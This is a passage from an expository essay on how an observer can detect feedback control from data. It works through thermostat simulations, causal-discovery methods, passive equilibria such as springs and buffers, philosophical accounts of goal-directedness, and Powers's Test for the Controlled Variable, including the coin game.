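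Kennaway also tried disturbances that were too fast for the controller. He reduced the gain to 1, so that the controller took about a second to respond, and made the disturbance change over a tenth of a second. The action still had no correlation with the result, and it no longer correlated with the disturbance either. Similarly, when people open a house's front door for a few seconds at a time, the cold air stops coming in before the heating responds. The temperature near the door follows the draughts, and there is no sign of a thermostat in the record. Kennaway expects a mixture of the two patterns at intermediate speeds.

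### Whether better measurements would help

One could reply that the analysts should have used all three columns at once. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes this point in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a set of class exercises. In his example, a householder checks the outdoor temperature each morning and sets the heating or cooling to compensate. On average this works perfectly, so the indoor temperature has no correlation with the weather. But the householder is a bit careless, and on some days the house gets slightly too much heat.

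These mistakes are enough to recover the true effects. Among equally cold mornings, the house will be a degree warmer when the householder accidentally supplied a degree too much heat. Regression, a standard method for estimating the separate effect of each variable, makes this comparison across all the mornings. With enough data, the estimates show that the weather and the heating have equal and opposite effects. The method fails only if the householder never makes a mistake, because the heating is then always the same on equally cold mornings.

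Shalizi's householder sets the heating according to the weather, which is feedforward, and never responds to the indoor temperature. With feedback, the method works only if the analyst can measure nearly all of the disturbance. In Kennaway's third simulation, the result should equal the action plus the disturbance, and the two matched perfectly when he recorded the whole disturbance. When he left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unrecorded, the correlation between the result and the action plus the recorded disturbance fell to 0.132, because the unrecorded part still varied about seven times as much as the result did.

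Kennaway doesn't run Shalizi's regression on this simulation, but his published figures show that it would put the effect of one unit of heating at about 0.02 units of room temperature, when the true figure is 1. The regression compares moments at which the recorded disturbance is the same. The heating runs harder at some of these moments because something unrecorded, such as an open window, is cooling the room. The extra heat offsets the cooling, so the temperature stays the same and the heat seems to have had no effect. In Shalizi's example, the extra heat was an accident, so nothing else was changing at the same time to hide its effect.

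Shalizi would probably not be surprised by this, since in another exercise he asks students to discuss the statement that feedback is "a mechanism for persistently violating faithfulness".

### Later methods for systems that compensate

Some later researchers accept that cancellation is common and try to find causes in spite of it. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) write in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* that cancelling influences may be unlikely in randomly generated models but are "*very likely* in practice due to the formation of control systems". In their example, gene A affects gene C both directly and through gene B. If the two effects cancel, suppressing A leaves C unchanged, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that A doesn't affect C.

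The boiler with an outdoor thermometer in the previous section has the same structure. Fixing the boiler's output would reveal the direct effect of cold weather on the room. Mazaheri and colleagues do the equivalent with genes. They disable B, so that A can no longer act through it, and then disable A as well. If C changes at this second step, A must affect C by some route that doesn't involve B.

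The method still needs an assumption, but a weaker one than Faithfulness. If one variable affects another only by a single direct route, intervening on the first has to change the second, since there is no other route whose effect could cancel the change. The method needs many experiments, often on several variables at once. The researchers tested it on simulated data because they had no real datasets with interventions on that scale. Their proofs also assume there are no loops, so they cover the outdoor thermometer but not a thermostat in the living room.

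*Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) does deal with loops. It studies perfect adaptation, in which a lasting change affects some variable only temporarily. Suppose 12 litres of water a minute run into a bath and the same amount drains out. If someone makes the drain 50% bigger, 18 litres a minute will run out at first. As the water level falls, the pressure at the drain drops, until the bath is two-thirds as deep as before and the outflow is back to 12 litres a minute. Someone who measured the outflow only before the change and long after it would think the size of the drain made no difference.

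In a bath, the water level determines the pressure, and the pressure drives the outflow. When an earlier researcher ran a standard causal discovery program on simulated baths that had settled, the program reversed the arrows, drawing them from outflow to pressure to water level. A bath senses nothing and isn't a controller, but its records mislead the program in much the same way as a controller's do.

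Blom and Mooij use this failure to detect adaptation. The easiest method is to change the input and keep recording, to see whether a variable moves and then comes back. If measurements are possible only after the system has settled, a researcher can alter a known part of the mechanism, such as the bath's drain. If the quantity that part most directly governs, which for the drain is the outflow, ends up unchanged, then under certain conditions the system must be capable of perfect adaptation.

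Blom and Mooij also applied the idea to a chain of proteins that carries signals inside cells. In their simulations, three of the four proteins returned to their original levels after a lasting change in the signal, and only the last one settled at a new level. This might explain why causal discovery programs have sometimes produced the reverse of the order biologists expect. But they don't present their model as realistic, and they doubt that the available measurements are good enough to settle how the chain works.

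Other researchers have had some success with loops that aren't known to control anything. *Causal Discovery from Heteroscedastic Stochastic Dynamical Systems under Imperfect Physical Models* (2026) describes a method that found between 90% and 98% of the true links in simulated feedback loops. But those loops were unstable, and unstable loops produce large movements that a program can analyze, while a good controller removes them. *Discovering Mechanistic Causality from Time Series* (2025) uses an approach from control theory that looks for equations connecting two series of measurements, rather than correlations between them. Under certain conditions, its tests can identify which series is the input and which is the output. An approach like this could in principle find the capacitor's equation from rapid samples. The direction of cause might be harder to determine because, as Kennaway points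 out, a power supply can set either the voltage or the current, and the equation is the same in both cases.

### Splitting variation into harmless and harmful parts

The methods above all test for links between different variables. Movement scientists also use the uncontrolled manifold method, introduced by John Scholz and Gregor Schöner in 1999, to study how a person's movements vary between attempts at the same task.

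Suppose someone presses down with two fingers and tries to produce a total of 10 newtons. On five attempts, the forces are 3 and 7, 4 and 6, 5 and 5, 6 and 4, and 7 and 3 newtons. Each finger's force has a variance of 2, but the total is 10 every time, so its variance is zero. If the fingers were independent, the total would have a variance of 4, by the rule for sums in the previous section.

The "uncontrolled manifold" is the set of all combinations that give the same result, here every pair of forces adding up to 10. On a graph with one finger's force on each axis, these pairs form a diagonal line. Scholz and Schöner called it uncontrolled because a person who cares only about the total has no reason to correct movements along the line, and needs to correct only movements off it, which change the total.

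The method measures the variance in each of these directions. In the example, the variance is 4 along the line and 0 across it, but real fingers won't be so exact. If each force still had a variance of 2 but the correlation were −0.8, the variance would be 3.6 along the line and 0.4 across it, a ratio of 9 to 1. Independent fingers with equal variances would give a ratio of 1 to 1. When a movement involves many joints, the researcher divides each variance by the number of independent directions it covers to make the comparison fair.

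The researcher can also test several possible goals on the same data. If the proposed goal is to keep the difference between the two forces constant, the harmless direction is the one in which both forces rise or fall together, and the ratio becomes 1 to 9. This is evidence that the person was controlling the total rather than the difference. Scholz and Schöner used the method in this way to study people standing up from a chair. They found that the position of the body's centre of mass was controlled, while the height of the head seemed no more controlled than the movements of the joints.

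A high ratio doesn't show that the person was correcting errors as they went. They might have decided before each attempt how to divide 10 newtons between the fingers, then carried out the plan without sensing the total. The ratio also can't show which finger compensates for which, for the same reason that the action and the disturbance were interchangeable in the previous section.

The main criticism of the method is that the ratio depends on how the researcher describes the movement. Suppose an arm moves up and down, and the directions of the upper arm and forearm, both measured from the horizontal, vary independently, each with a variance of 1. If the proposed goal is to keep the forearm's direction constant, the upper arm's variation is harmless and the forearm's is harmful. The ratio of harmless to harmful variation is therefore 1 to 1, which is no sign of control.

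Another researcher might record the same movements using the upper arm's direction and the angle of the elbow. The forearm's direction is now the sum of these two numbers, just as the total force was the sum of the finger forces. The harmless variance is 2.5 and the harmful variance is 0.5, a ratio of 5 to 1. This looks like strong evidence of control, because the elbow bends to make up for the movement of the upper arm.

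To choose between the two descriptions, a researcher has to know what the arm would do if nobody were controlling the forearm. If the elbow were stiff, the forearm would swing with the upper arm, and keeping their directions independent would take some compensation. If the forearm were hanging loosely, it would point at the ground wherever the upper arm went, and the elbow angle would change by just the right amount without any control.

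## Steady results without a controller, and controllers without steady results

A forearm that hangs loosely is in passive equilibrium. If someone pushes it aside, its own weight brings it back, with no sensing and no separate supply of energy. An observer who has only a record of how such a system behaves can easily mistake it for a controller. An observer can also overlook a real controller, because the result may wander even while the controller is running at full power.

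### Things that stay steady by themselves

Kennaway uses the example of a ball in a bowl. Under a steady push, the ball rolls a little way up the side and stops where the slope's backward pull equals the push. A harder push takes it slightly higher, where the pull is stronger. So the pull varies, it affects where the ball goes, and the ball stays near the bottom, which it wouldn't do if the pull were the same everywhere. All four premises about the heated house hold for the ball too, and it is correct to conclude that something offsets the disturbance, but that something is only the shape of the bowl.

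Kennaway treats a nail as a similar case with a much stiffer spring. A picture very slightly bends the nail it hangs on, and the bent metal pushes up exactly as hard as the picture pulls down. With a heavier picture, the upward push grows to match.

Chemical buffers do the same with acidity. Pure water has a pH of 7, and lower numbers are more acidic. Adding a hundredth of a mole of strong acid to a litre of water lowers its pH to 2. Suppose the litre also contains a tenth of a mole each of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, and acetate, which binds the hydrogen ions that make a solution acidic. Its pH then starts at about 4.76, and the same dose lowers it only to 4.67. The acetate takes up nearly all the added hydrogen ions, so its uptake rises and falls with the dose. Someone who saw only the doses and the pH readings might suspect that a device was neutralising acid on demand.

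The buffer stops working when the acetate runs out, but that doesn't distinguish it from a controller, since controllers have limits too. Finding a buffer doesn't rule out a controller either. Blood contains chemical buffers that absorb acid immediately, and the brain also adjusts breathing to keep carbon dioxide, which makes blood more acidic, within a narrow range.

Sometimes a variable stays steady because the disturbance never reached it. If thirty guests come to dinner and eat in the garden, the dining room may stay at 20°C without a thermostat, but an observer who doesn't know where they ate may credit one. Kennaway therefore asks for both a clear physical route by which the disturbance should move the variable and a variable that doesn't move.

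An observer can also mistake luck for control by choosing the case after seeing the results. Four independent nights give a correlation of −0.995 or stronger by luck about once in 400 tries, as calculated earlier. If an observer compares the weather with the readings of 400 unrelated machines over four nights, about one machine should look like an excellent thermostat. Another week of readings from that machine would almost certainly show that the correlation was luck.

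### The pinball machine

The pinball that commenters discussed under *Belief in Intelligence* ends up in the hole because the table slopes towards it and nearly every path leads there. It differs from the ball in the bowl because its varying bounces don't offset anything. A pinball that has bounced left can reach the hole without a bounce to the right.

The commenter who raised the example asked whether gravity was "really such a genius". One reply was to imagine the hole raised or behind a barrier. The ball would then come to rest somewhere else, whereas a friend driving to the airport would go round a roadblock. Another reply was that, under gravity, water doesn't flow up a small rise to reach a longer drop beyond it. A driver does the equivalent when he heads away from the airport to reach a motorway.

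In a further reply, a commenter argued that the difference is in what the observer has to know. If you know how likely the ball is to go left or right at each bumper, you can work out that it will reach the bottom without thinking about where it will finish. The commenter thought that knowing the probability of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough, and that you would also need to know he is trying to win.

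This is not quite right, because someone who knew the true probability of every move by both players in every position could work out how often Kasparov wins, just as with the ball. Knowing his aim is useful because nobody has those probabilities. So the reply describes a difference in what the observer knows, and doesn't show that the pinball table and the chess player work differently inside.

Two commenters credited the designer. One said that agency starts to make sense when we consider the machine's designer, who wanted a game that would attract players and last a suitable time even for skilled ones. The other wrote that the genius lay in making a pinball machine that works, and that the driver and Kasparov are also finely tuned products of some earlier process.

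The designer reply also applies to other passive systems. A potter shaped the bowl and a chemist mixed the buffer, each adjusting it until the result held steady and then leaving it alone. An observer who infers control from the steady result would be right that someone had exercised it, but wrong about when and where. The reply therefore doesn't support Kennaway's claim that the controller is inside the black box now. It also doesn't apply to a boulder at the bottom of a valley, which is just as steady even though nobody designed the valley.

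### A spring with the same record as a thermostat

Blocking the hole exposes the pinball, but some passive systems are harder to tell from a controller. Picture a trolley on a level track. A soft spring joins it to a wall and pulls back with 1 newton for every centimetre the trolley moves, so a steady push of D newtons moves it D centimetres. Now add a stiff spring that pulls back with 19 newtons per centimetre. Let P be the trolley's distance from its resting point and O the force from the stiff spring. Once the trolley has settled, the forces on it balance, which gives:

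P = O + D

O = −19P

These are the equations of the thermostat in the first section, with R = 0 and a gain of 19. A push of 10 newtons to the left leaves the trolley 0.5 centimetres left of its resting point, with the stiff spring pulling back at 9.5 newtons. Likewise, the room on the cold night settled 0.5 degrees below 20°C, with the heating adding 9.5 degrees. A push of 4 newtons gives 0.2 centimetres and 3.8 newtons, the same figures as on the milder night. Without units on the three columns, no statistical test can distinguish the trolley from the thermostat, because the numbers are identical.

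Readings taken before things settle would separate these two. The heating was still at zero when the room was furthest from 20°C, whereas the spring always pulls hardest when the trolley is furthest from its resting point. This depends on the heater being slow, however, and other controllers match a spring at every moment. In one of Kennaway's simulations, mentioned in the previous section, the output is proportional to the error and its effects build up in the environment. With the reference at zero and one disturbance added to the output, it obeys:

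dP/dt = O + D

O = −kP

An object on a spring in thick syrup obeys the same two equations, given suitable units, because the syrup makes the object's speed proportional to the total force on it.

Kennaway says that controllers differ from passive systems in that they draw on a source of energy and typically have very little or no lasting error. He calls the lack of error almost their defining characteristic, but the size of the error doesn't distinguish controllers from passive systems in the cases above. The simulated controller settles with an error as large as D/k, as he notes, and a nail has almost no error.

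An error of exactly zero looks more promising. Kennaway's integrating controller, whose output keeps changing until the error is gone, achieves this for any constant disturbance. A spring can't, because it exerts no force unless something has moved it. But some passive systems can. Suppose someone connects a capacitor and a resistor in series and applies a varying voltage D across the pair. Let P be the voltage across the resistor, and let O be minus the voltage across the capacitor. The two voltages add up to D, so P = O + D. The current is proportional to P, and it charges the capacitor, so:

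dO/dt = −kP

Here k depends only on the sizes of the two components. These are the equations of Kennaway's integrating controller with R = 0. If the applied voltage stays constant, the capacitor charges until the voltage across the resistor is zero. With k at 100 and the same random disturbance, the circuit would reproduce all his correlations, including the −0.999 between action and disturbance. So his contrast holds for the ball in the bowl, but not for passive systems in general.

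The remaining criterion is the source of energy. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) had made the same distinction earlier in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive if all of that energy comes from the immediate input. The spring returns only the energy it received from the push, and the capacitor stores only the energy supplied by the applied voltage. A boiler's heat comes from fuel rather than from the cold weather. This criterion gives the right answer in every case so far, but the three columns of figures don't show where the energy comes from.

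Whether an observer finds a source of energy in the box also depends on where they draw its edge. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a bird's soaring flight as passive because the energy stays outside the bird, although a bird circling in rising air is presumably steering. *The Things We Do*, a book about behaviour, uses the flush toilet as its first example of a feedback-control device. A float rises with the water and shuts the valve at the right level. Pressure in the supply pipe fills the tank, so an observer who drew the box around the tank alone would find no source of energy in it.

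Having a source of energy isn't enough either. A boiler on a timer burns as much fuel as one with a thermostat.

### Interventions that separate them

An observer who can interfere with the system can do better by cutting its power. A heated room then cools down, while a trolley on springs has no power to cut. But some things that aren't controllers also pass this test. A compass needle inside a coil of wire lines up with the coil's magnetic field while a strong current flows, and swings back if someone nudges it. When the current stops, the needle turns north. The coil used energy to hold the needle in line without sensing anything.

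Misleading the sensor tests for sensing directly. If a candle warms a thermostat's sensor by b degrees, as in Kennaway's exercise, and hardly affects the rest of the room, the controller acts on P + b instead of P:

O = −k(P + b)

P = (D − kb) / (1 + k)

With a gain of 19 and a candle that adds 5 degrees, the room on the cold night settles at 14.75°C instead of 19.5°C. Kennaway warns that someone who doesn't know about the thermostat might notice that the furnace burns less when a candle is near and start looking for a candle detector, which doesn't exist.

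The trolley has no sensor, but moving the far end of the stiff spring is closely equivalent to giving one a false reading. According to the same equation, moving that end by 5 centimetres shifts the trolley by 4.75. The difference is that the person moving it has to pull against the stiff spring and supply all the energy that shifts the trolley. A candle gives off less than a hundredth of the heat of a typical boiler, yet it lowers the temperature of a whole house by warming the thermostat's sensor. If a small signal changes a large output in this way, the system is drawing on energy that didn't come from the signal.

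The observer can also block the usual action. This identifies systems that have more than one way to reach a result, such as a person who lights a fire when the radiators fail. An ordinary thermostat fails this test because it has nothing else to switch on.

| Intervention | Trolley on springs | Compass in a coil | Room thermostat | Person tending a stove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the energy supply | Nothing to cut | Needle turns away | Room cools | Room cools, unless the person finds other fuel |
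| Give the sensor a false reading | No sensor | No sensor | Room settles at the wrong temperature | Room settles at the wrong temperature |
| Block the usual action | Trolley moves further | Needle turns away | Room cools | Person heats the room some other way |

### James's frogs

In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, William James (1918) used blocked actions as his test for a mind. He used air bubbles and a frog to make the same contrast as the iron filings and Romeo. Bubbles rise through a pail of water, but if someone holds an upturned jar of water over them, they lodge under its bottom, although a short detour round the rim would free them. A frog in the same position needs air and searches until it finds the rim. James concluded that pursuing ends and choosing means are "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality".

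James noted that physiologists were already applying this test to headless frogs. If acid irritates such a frog's right knee, its right foot wipes the acid off. If the experimenter has amputated that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Pflüger and Lewes argued that mere machinery couldn't do this, because a trigger that fires the right barrel of a gun doesn't fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. James added that some frogs only wave the stump, and he declined to say whether the two men's conclusion was sound.

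He also reported the philosopher Otto Liebmann's argument that clockwork can't notice that it is running too fast and try to correct itself. By then, however, engineers had been fitting steam engines with governors for about a century, and a governor corrects an engine's speed. It has only one way to do this, so it would fail the frog's test, but it shows that correcting an error doesn't require a mind.

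### Definitions of goal-directed behaviour

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to define purpose for both animals and machines without referring to their internal workings. They called active behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal. By a goal, they meant a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful by this definition, but a clock isn't, because it runs in an orderly way without moving towards any final condition.

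They also said that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, meaning that the remaining error controls what the object does. Yet they listed some purposeful behaviour as having no feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct. They could say both because they required only some signal from the goal at some time. The snake sees the frog before the strike but not during it.

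The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised nearly every term in this definition. It counts any change of an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a perfectly still object behaves whenever the things around it move. It also leaves "correlation" undefined, and in ordinary use the word means only that two things stand in some relation. A firework that lands in a pond would then count as purposeful, because it has its own energy and finishes in a definite spatial relation to the pond. Requiring negative feedback excludes the firework, but then that requirement alone determines what counts as purposeful.

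Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in a human purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to him in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. According to Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, their reply gave the example of a weapon whose organisation leads it to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. If they are right, the intentions of the pinball machine's designer don't determine what the machine's goal is, or whether it has one.

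Other philosophers looked for patterns of behaviour that distinguish goal-directed systems. R. B. Braithwaite (1953) relied on plasticity, which Tugby defines as reaching the same outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. This definition fits a driver who reaches the airport from any address, but also a pinball or a ball in a bowl. Later versions add persistence, which means the system makes changes to compensate for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the outcome. A falcon shows both, since it can start from anywhere in a field and changes course when its prey does. Persistence excludes the pinball, but the ball in the bowl can still qualify, because the pull of the slope changes to compensate for a push.

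Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) proposed a more exact pattern, which he called directive correlation. An earlier event affects both the environment and the system's response, and over a range of such events, the response always matches the environment in the way needed to produce a certain later outcome. The boiler with a thermometer on an outside wall is an example, with cold weather as the earlier event. The boiler never senses the indoor temperature, so Sommerhoff's definition covers more than feedback control.

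Ernest Nagel (1961) added a condition to exclude passive equilibrium. The quantities that compensate for each other must be independent, meaning that the laws of nature alone don't fix one given the other. The ball's position in the bowl determines the pull on it through the law of gravity, so position and pull aren't independent. A boiler's output and the room's temperature are independent, because without a thermostat connecting them, the boiler could run at any output whatever the temperature.

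Nagel's condition sorts these cases correctly, but an observer can't apply it to a record of settled values. The trolley and the thermostat both obey O = −19P, and the figures don't show whether a law or a wire is responsible. Finding out requires trying to change the boiler's output while the room's temperature stays the same. It is also somewhat unclear how much of the trolley's behaviour is due to law and how much to arrangement, because somebody attached the stiff spring and could detach it.

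### Goals that systems miss or never had

All these definitions work best when the system succeeds. Tugby discusses the problem that some goal-directed behaviour rarely or never reaches its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues had described a machine that chases a moving light but overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and finally misses altogether. It is unclear how an observer who can't count successes could distinguish this machine from one that isn't chasing anything.

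An observer also can't be sure which goal the system has missed. Israel Scheffler, who raised this problem in 1963, imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing comes out. The cat may be after a mouse, but its crouching would fit equally well if it were after a bird.

The usual reply is to ask what the system would have done in other circumstances. For example, the cat would have pounced if a mouse had come out. This helps with the overshooting machine, which would presumably have turned the other way if the light had been on its other side. It helps less with the cat, which would probably have gone for a bird too, because these responses show which animals the cat is ready to hunt but perhaps not which one it is waiting for.

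Tugby argues that the most obvious definitions along these lines either have counterexamples or are trivial. The definition "it would reach the goal if nothing prevented it", for instance, is true of any stone, whatever place is named as its goal. He compares this with philosophers' attempts to define dispositions such as fragility, which a glass has even if it never breaks. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property of the same kind, one that can't be replaced by a list of behaviours. If so, the observer would still use much the same method, just as we would still test whether a glass is fragile by hitting it.

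People can pursue goals that they can't reach. The 1943 definition requires a search to end in a correlation with the thing sought, which can't happen when a person searches the house for keys that fell into a river. Control theory handles such cases fairly well because it places the reference inside the controller. If someone sets a thermostat to 30°C in a house that the heater can't warm past 22°C, the reference is still 30°C, which explains why the heater never stops.

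A single action can also serve several goals. A thermostat that holds a room at 20°C keeps the butter soft and the piano in tune, and an observer can't tell from the record alone which of these results the system controls. The observer would have to experiment, for example by moving the butter to a colder room to see whether the heating responds.

Much of this debate assumes that a system either has a goal or doesn't. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, warn that either/or questions discourage people from exploring alternatives. McShea had earlier proposed that goal-directed things usually move within some larger structure that guides them, as a gradient of food guides a bacterium back when it strays. This makes the bowl and the gradient look more alike than Nagel would allow. It often makes more sense to ask how much a system controls something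 than whether it is a controller. A thermostat with a gain of 0.1 senses the temperature and burns fuel in response, but removes only an eleventh of the effect of the weather. There is no gain at which it begins to count as a controller.

### Controllers that leave no steady result

Control can go unnoticed when a thermostat is overloaded, as well as when it is weak. Suppose a heater can add at most 12 degrees, and on three cold nights the unheated house would settle at 6°C, 2°C and −2°C. The heater runs at full power every night, and the house settles at 18°C, 14°C and 10°C. The action stays the same while the result varies with the weather, which is the opposite of the pattern Kennaway described. A heater with no thermostat, stuck at full power, would produce the same heat output and temperatures.

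Experimenters can themselves stop a controller from producing steady results. Kennaway points out that if someone tries to set a controlled variable to a chosen value, either the controller resists and they fail, or they overpower it and are no longer watching it in normal operation. He advises keeping disturbances within the size and speed that the controller can handle.

Feedback can even make the result less steady. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared their overshooting machine to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. An observer who looked only for a steady path would miss that the patient was aiming at the mouth the whole time.

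Delay has a similar effect. Kennaway notes that if the output of his integrating controller takes λ seconds to reach the controlled variable, the gain has to stay below about 1/λ to avoid instability. If the water in a shower takes 5 seconds to travel from the tap, the limit is about 0.2 per second. Someone who finds the water 10 degrees too cold therefore has to warm it by less than about 2 degrees each second. Many people turn the tap faster than that, and the water alternates between too hot and too cold.

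A moving reference hides control in a different way, as the simulations in the previous section showed. References often move because another controller is setting them, an arrangement engineers call cascade control. For example, a driver who keeps a fixed gap behind a lorry has to change speed whenever the lorry does. An observer who records only the car's speed will see it rise and fall without settling at any value, even though the driver is controlling that speed closely. To find the steady quantity, the observer has to think of measuring the gap.

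The most misleading case is two controllers that act on the same variable with different references. Let O₁ and O₂ be their outputs:

P = O₁ + O₂ + D

P = (k₁R₁ + k₂R₂ + D) / (1 + k₁ + k₂)

Suppose a room has a heater set to 24°C and an air conditioner set to 16°C, each with a gain of 19. Measured from 20°C, the references are 4 and −4, so they cancel in the formula. If the machines have unlimited power, the room settles at about 19.7°C on the cold night and 19.9°C on the milder one. On the cold night, the heater adds about 81 degrees while the air conditioner removes 71. An observer who sees only the temperature and the net heat will infer a single controller with a reference of 20°C, although neither machine is set to that temperature.

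Real machines have limited power, and if each can change the temperature by at most 15 degrees, both run at full power in mild weather and cancel out. If the room would have settled between about 16.8°C and 23.2°C without them, it settles at the same temperature with them. The temperature follows the weather even though both machines are sensing the room and using a great deal of energy. One of them regains control only when the weather takes the room outside that range.

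Chess between equals is a conflict of this kind. Each player adapts every move to the other's, but each wins about half the decisive games, as two people moving pieces at random would. Their skill would show in matches against weaker opponents. Strong, evenly matched players also draw many of their games, though usually neither was aiming for a draw. An observer who didn't know the rules might conclude from these draws that both players wanted them.

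## Finding the controlled variable by disturbing it

An observer who records only the speed of a car that is following a lorry has chosen the wrong quantity, and recording it for longer won't help. A better approach is to guess what the driver might be controlling, push on it, and see whether something pushes back. Perceptual control theory, which grew out of Powers's work, has a procedure for this called the Test for the Controlled Variable. Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, set it out for readers of the computer magazine BYTE. In outline, his nine steps are:

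1. Choose a variable.
2. Disturb it directly, by different amounts and in different directions.
3. Predict what each disturbance would do if no controller were acting.
4. Measure what each disturbance actually does.
5. If the actual effect is about as large as the predicted one, stop. You have found no controller.
6. If it is much smaller, look for whatever is opposing the disturbance, and check that the opposition varies systematically.
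7. Look for a way in which the system could sense the variable. If you find none, stop, because you haven't shown that a controller exists.
8. Block the sensor. If control continues, it was the wrong sensor.
9. If the variable passes every step, it is the controlled variable, and the state in which it stays is the reference.

An observer who has to stop partway can go back to the first step with a different guess.

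Powers gives the example of a life-sized statue that barely tilts when you push it. If you find an iron rod propping it up from behind, you were wrong to predict that it would tilt more, and you have no reason to suspect a controller. But suppose that whenever you push the statue east, its base tilts west by just enough to cancel the push. You trace the wires from the motors under the base to a black box and find a photocell nearby. You guess that the box uses the photocell to monitor the statue, so you cover it. This turns on the floodlights, but the statue still resists your pushes. Then you find four strain gauges in the base, which detect where the statue's weight is bearing down. After you disconnect them, a push tilts the statue.

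The last discovery confirms that the box contains a control system, but corrects your assumption that it controls the statue's angle. The box senses only where the weight bears down. If someone hung a heavy coat on one arm of an upright statue, the box would presumably tilt the statue to bring the weight back to the centre.

The search for a sensor also excludes the trolley on springs from the previous section, which would pass the first six steps. Accordingly, Runkel (2003), in *Do it yourself*, a chapter of games that demonstrate control, treats a smaller effect than predicted as a strong clue rather than proof. But he thinks that if a disturbance has its full predicted effect, there is certainly no control system. This is too strong, because the full effect shows only that nothing opposed that particular disturbance at that time. A heater already running at full power can't counter any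 further cooling, and a thermostat that switches on at 20 degrees and off at 21 doesn't react if someone warms its sensor from 20.4 to 20.6.

### The coin game

Powers devised a game that shows how the Test works, and Runkel gives its rules. One player, the controller, lays four coins on a table in some pattern and secretly writes down the pattern. The other player, the experimenter, moves one or more coins. If this spoils the pattern, the controller has to restore it, either by undoing the move or in some other way. Otherwise the controller says "no error". The experimenter keeps going until they are sure they can make three moves that will bring a correction and three that won't. If they are right, the players compare their descriptions of the pattern.

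Suppose four American coins lie in a straight row, in the order dime, nickel, penny, quarter. The experimenter guesses that the pattern is a straight line and pushes the nickel an inch out of the row, but the controller says "no error". The experimenter then swaps the dime and the quarter, and the controller swaps them back. This suggests that the controller is maintaining the order of the coins rather than the straight line. The order is alphabetical, which is one of the patterns Runkel mentions. It can't be by size, because a penny is smaller than a nickel, or by value, because a dime is worth more than a nickel or a penny.

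In this example, the experimenter learned as much from "no error" as from the correction, because "no error" ruled out every pattern that the move would have spoiled. Someone who only watched the coins would not have learned either fact.

Three successful moves of each kind don't guarantee that the experimenter has found the pattern. Random guessing would predict all six responses correctly only once in 64 games, so luck is unlikely. But a wrong hypothesis can predict the same six responses as the right one. If the controller wants the coins both in a straight line and in alphabetical order, an experimenter who considers only the line and never swaps two coins will predict every response correctly. Runkel says experimenters are quite often sure of a pattern and then discover that the actual one was very different.

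Sometimes the players disagree only about words. In one of Runkel's examples, the experimenter says the coins made a Z, the controller says an N, and an onlooker thinks they made a zigzag. If the descriptions allow exactly the same arrangements, no move can distinguish them.

### Measuring resistance to disturbance

In the coin game, the controller either corrects a move or doesn't. For a quantity that varies continuously, the observer needs a measure of how much it resists. MindReadings' *Control of Size*, a demonstration on Marken's website, uses a "stability factor":

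S = 1 − Vobs / Vexp

Vobs is the measured variance of the quantity, and Vexp is the variance it would have if nothing controlled it. A value near 1 means the quantity moved far less than expected, and a value near 0 means it moved about as much as expected.

If a house's temperature would vary from night to night with a standard deviation of 5 degrees under constant heating, Vexp is 25. The thermostat with a gain of 19 cuts the standard deviation to 0.25 degrees, so Vobs is 0.0625 and S is 0.9975. A thermostat with a gain of 0.1 leaves a standard deviation of about 4.5 degrees, and S is only 0.17. If the heating varies as much as the weather but independently of it, the variances add, so Vobs is 50 and S is −1. A negative S means that the action made the result less steady.

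The stability factor S is 1 − ρ² in the notation of the second section, so the limit on the correlation between action and disturbance becomes r ≤ −√S. For example, a stability factor of 0.9 requires a correlation of about −0.95 or stronger.

*Nature of Control*, another demonstration on the MindReadings site, instead divides expected variation by observed variation. In terms of variance, the thermostat with a gain of 19 would score 400. The site calls both measures "stability", but a score of 1 means perfect control on the earlier scale and no control on this one.

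Neither measure requires the observer to know the reference. If someone holds a cursor about 100 pixels to the right of a target, the variance of its distance from the target is small, so both measures show good control. The average distance is an estimate of the reference. An observer who assumed the person was aiming at the target would treat that distance as error and think they were doing badly.

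Both measures fail when the reference moves, but a sudden disturbance can still reveal the controller. In one computer demonstration, five numbers move around the screen in exactly the same way, but only one is a control system. If the user jerks the mouse, all five jump in that direction. Four of them carry on from their new positions, while the fifth returns to the path it was following. The user can see this without knowing where the fifth number was going.

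### Choosing between candidates

The Test is most useful when several quantities might be the controlled one. In the experiment that Powers described in BYTE, a person watches three cursors, each of which a different slow disturbance pushes left and right. A single handle moves all three at once, with the middle one going the opposite way:

C₁ = D₁ + H

C₂ = D₂ − H

C₃ = D₃ + H

The person picks one cursor and holds it still for about a minute, but can't see the disturbance acting on it. Powers reports that the handle's movements typically have a correlation of about 0.995 in size with that disturbance, and only about 0.1 with the cursor itself.

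Marken turned this into a computer game in *The Test for the Controlled Variable*. The player uses the mouse to make one of three characters dodge or eat a stream of doughnuts, but the mouse moves all three. An onlooker can't tell which character the player is moving on purpose, but the program can identify it by calculating the correlation between each character's movements and the disturbance applied to it, then choosing the character with the lowest correlation.

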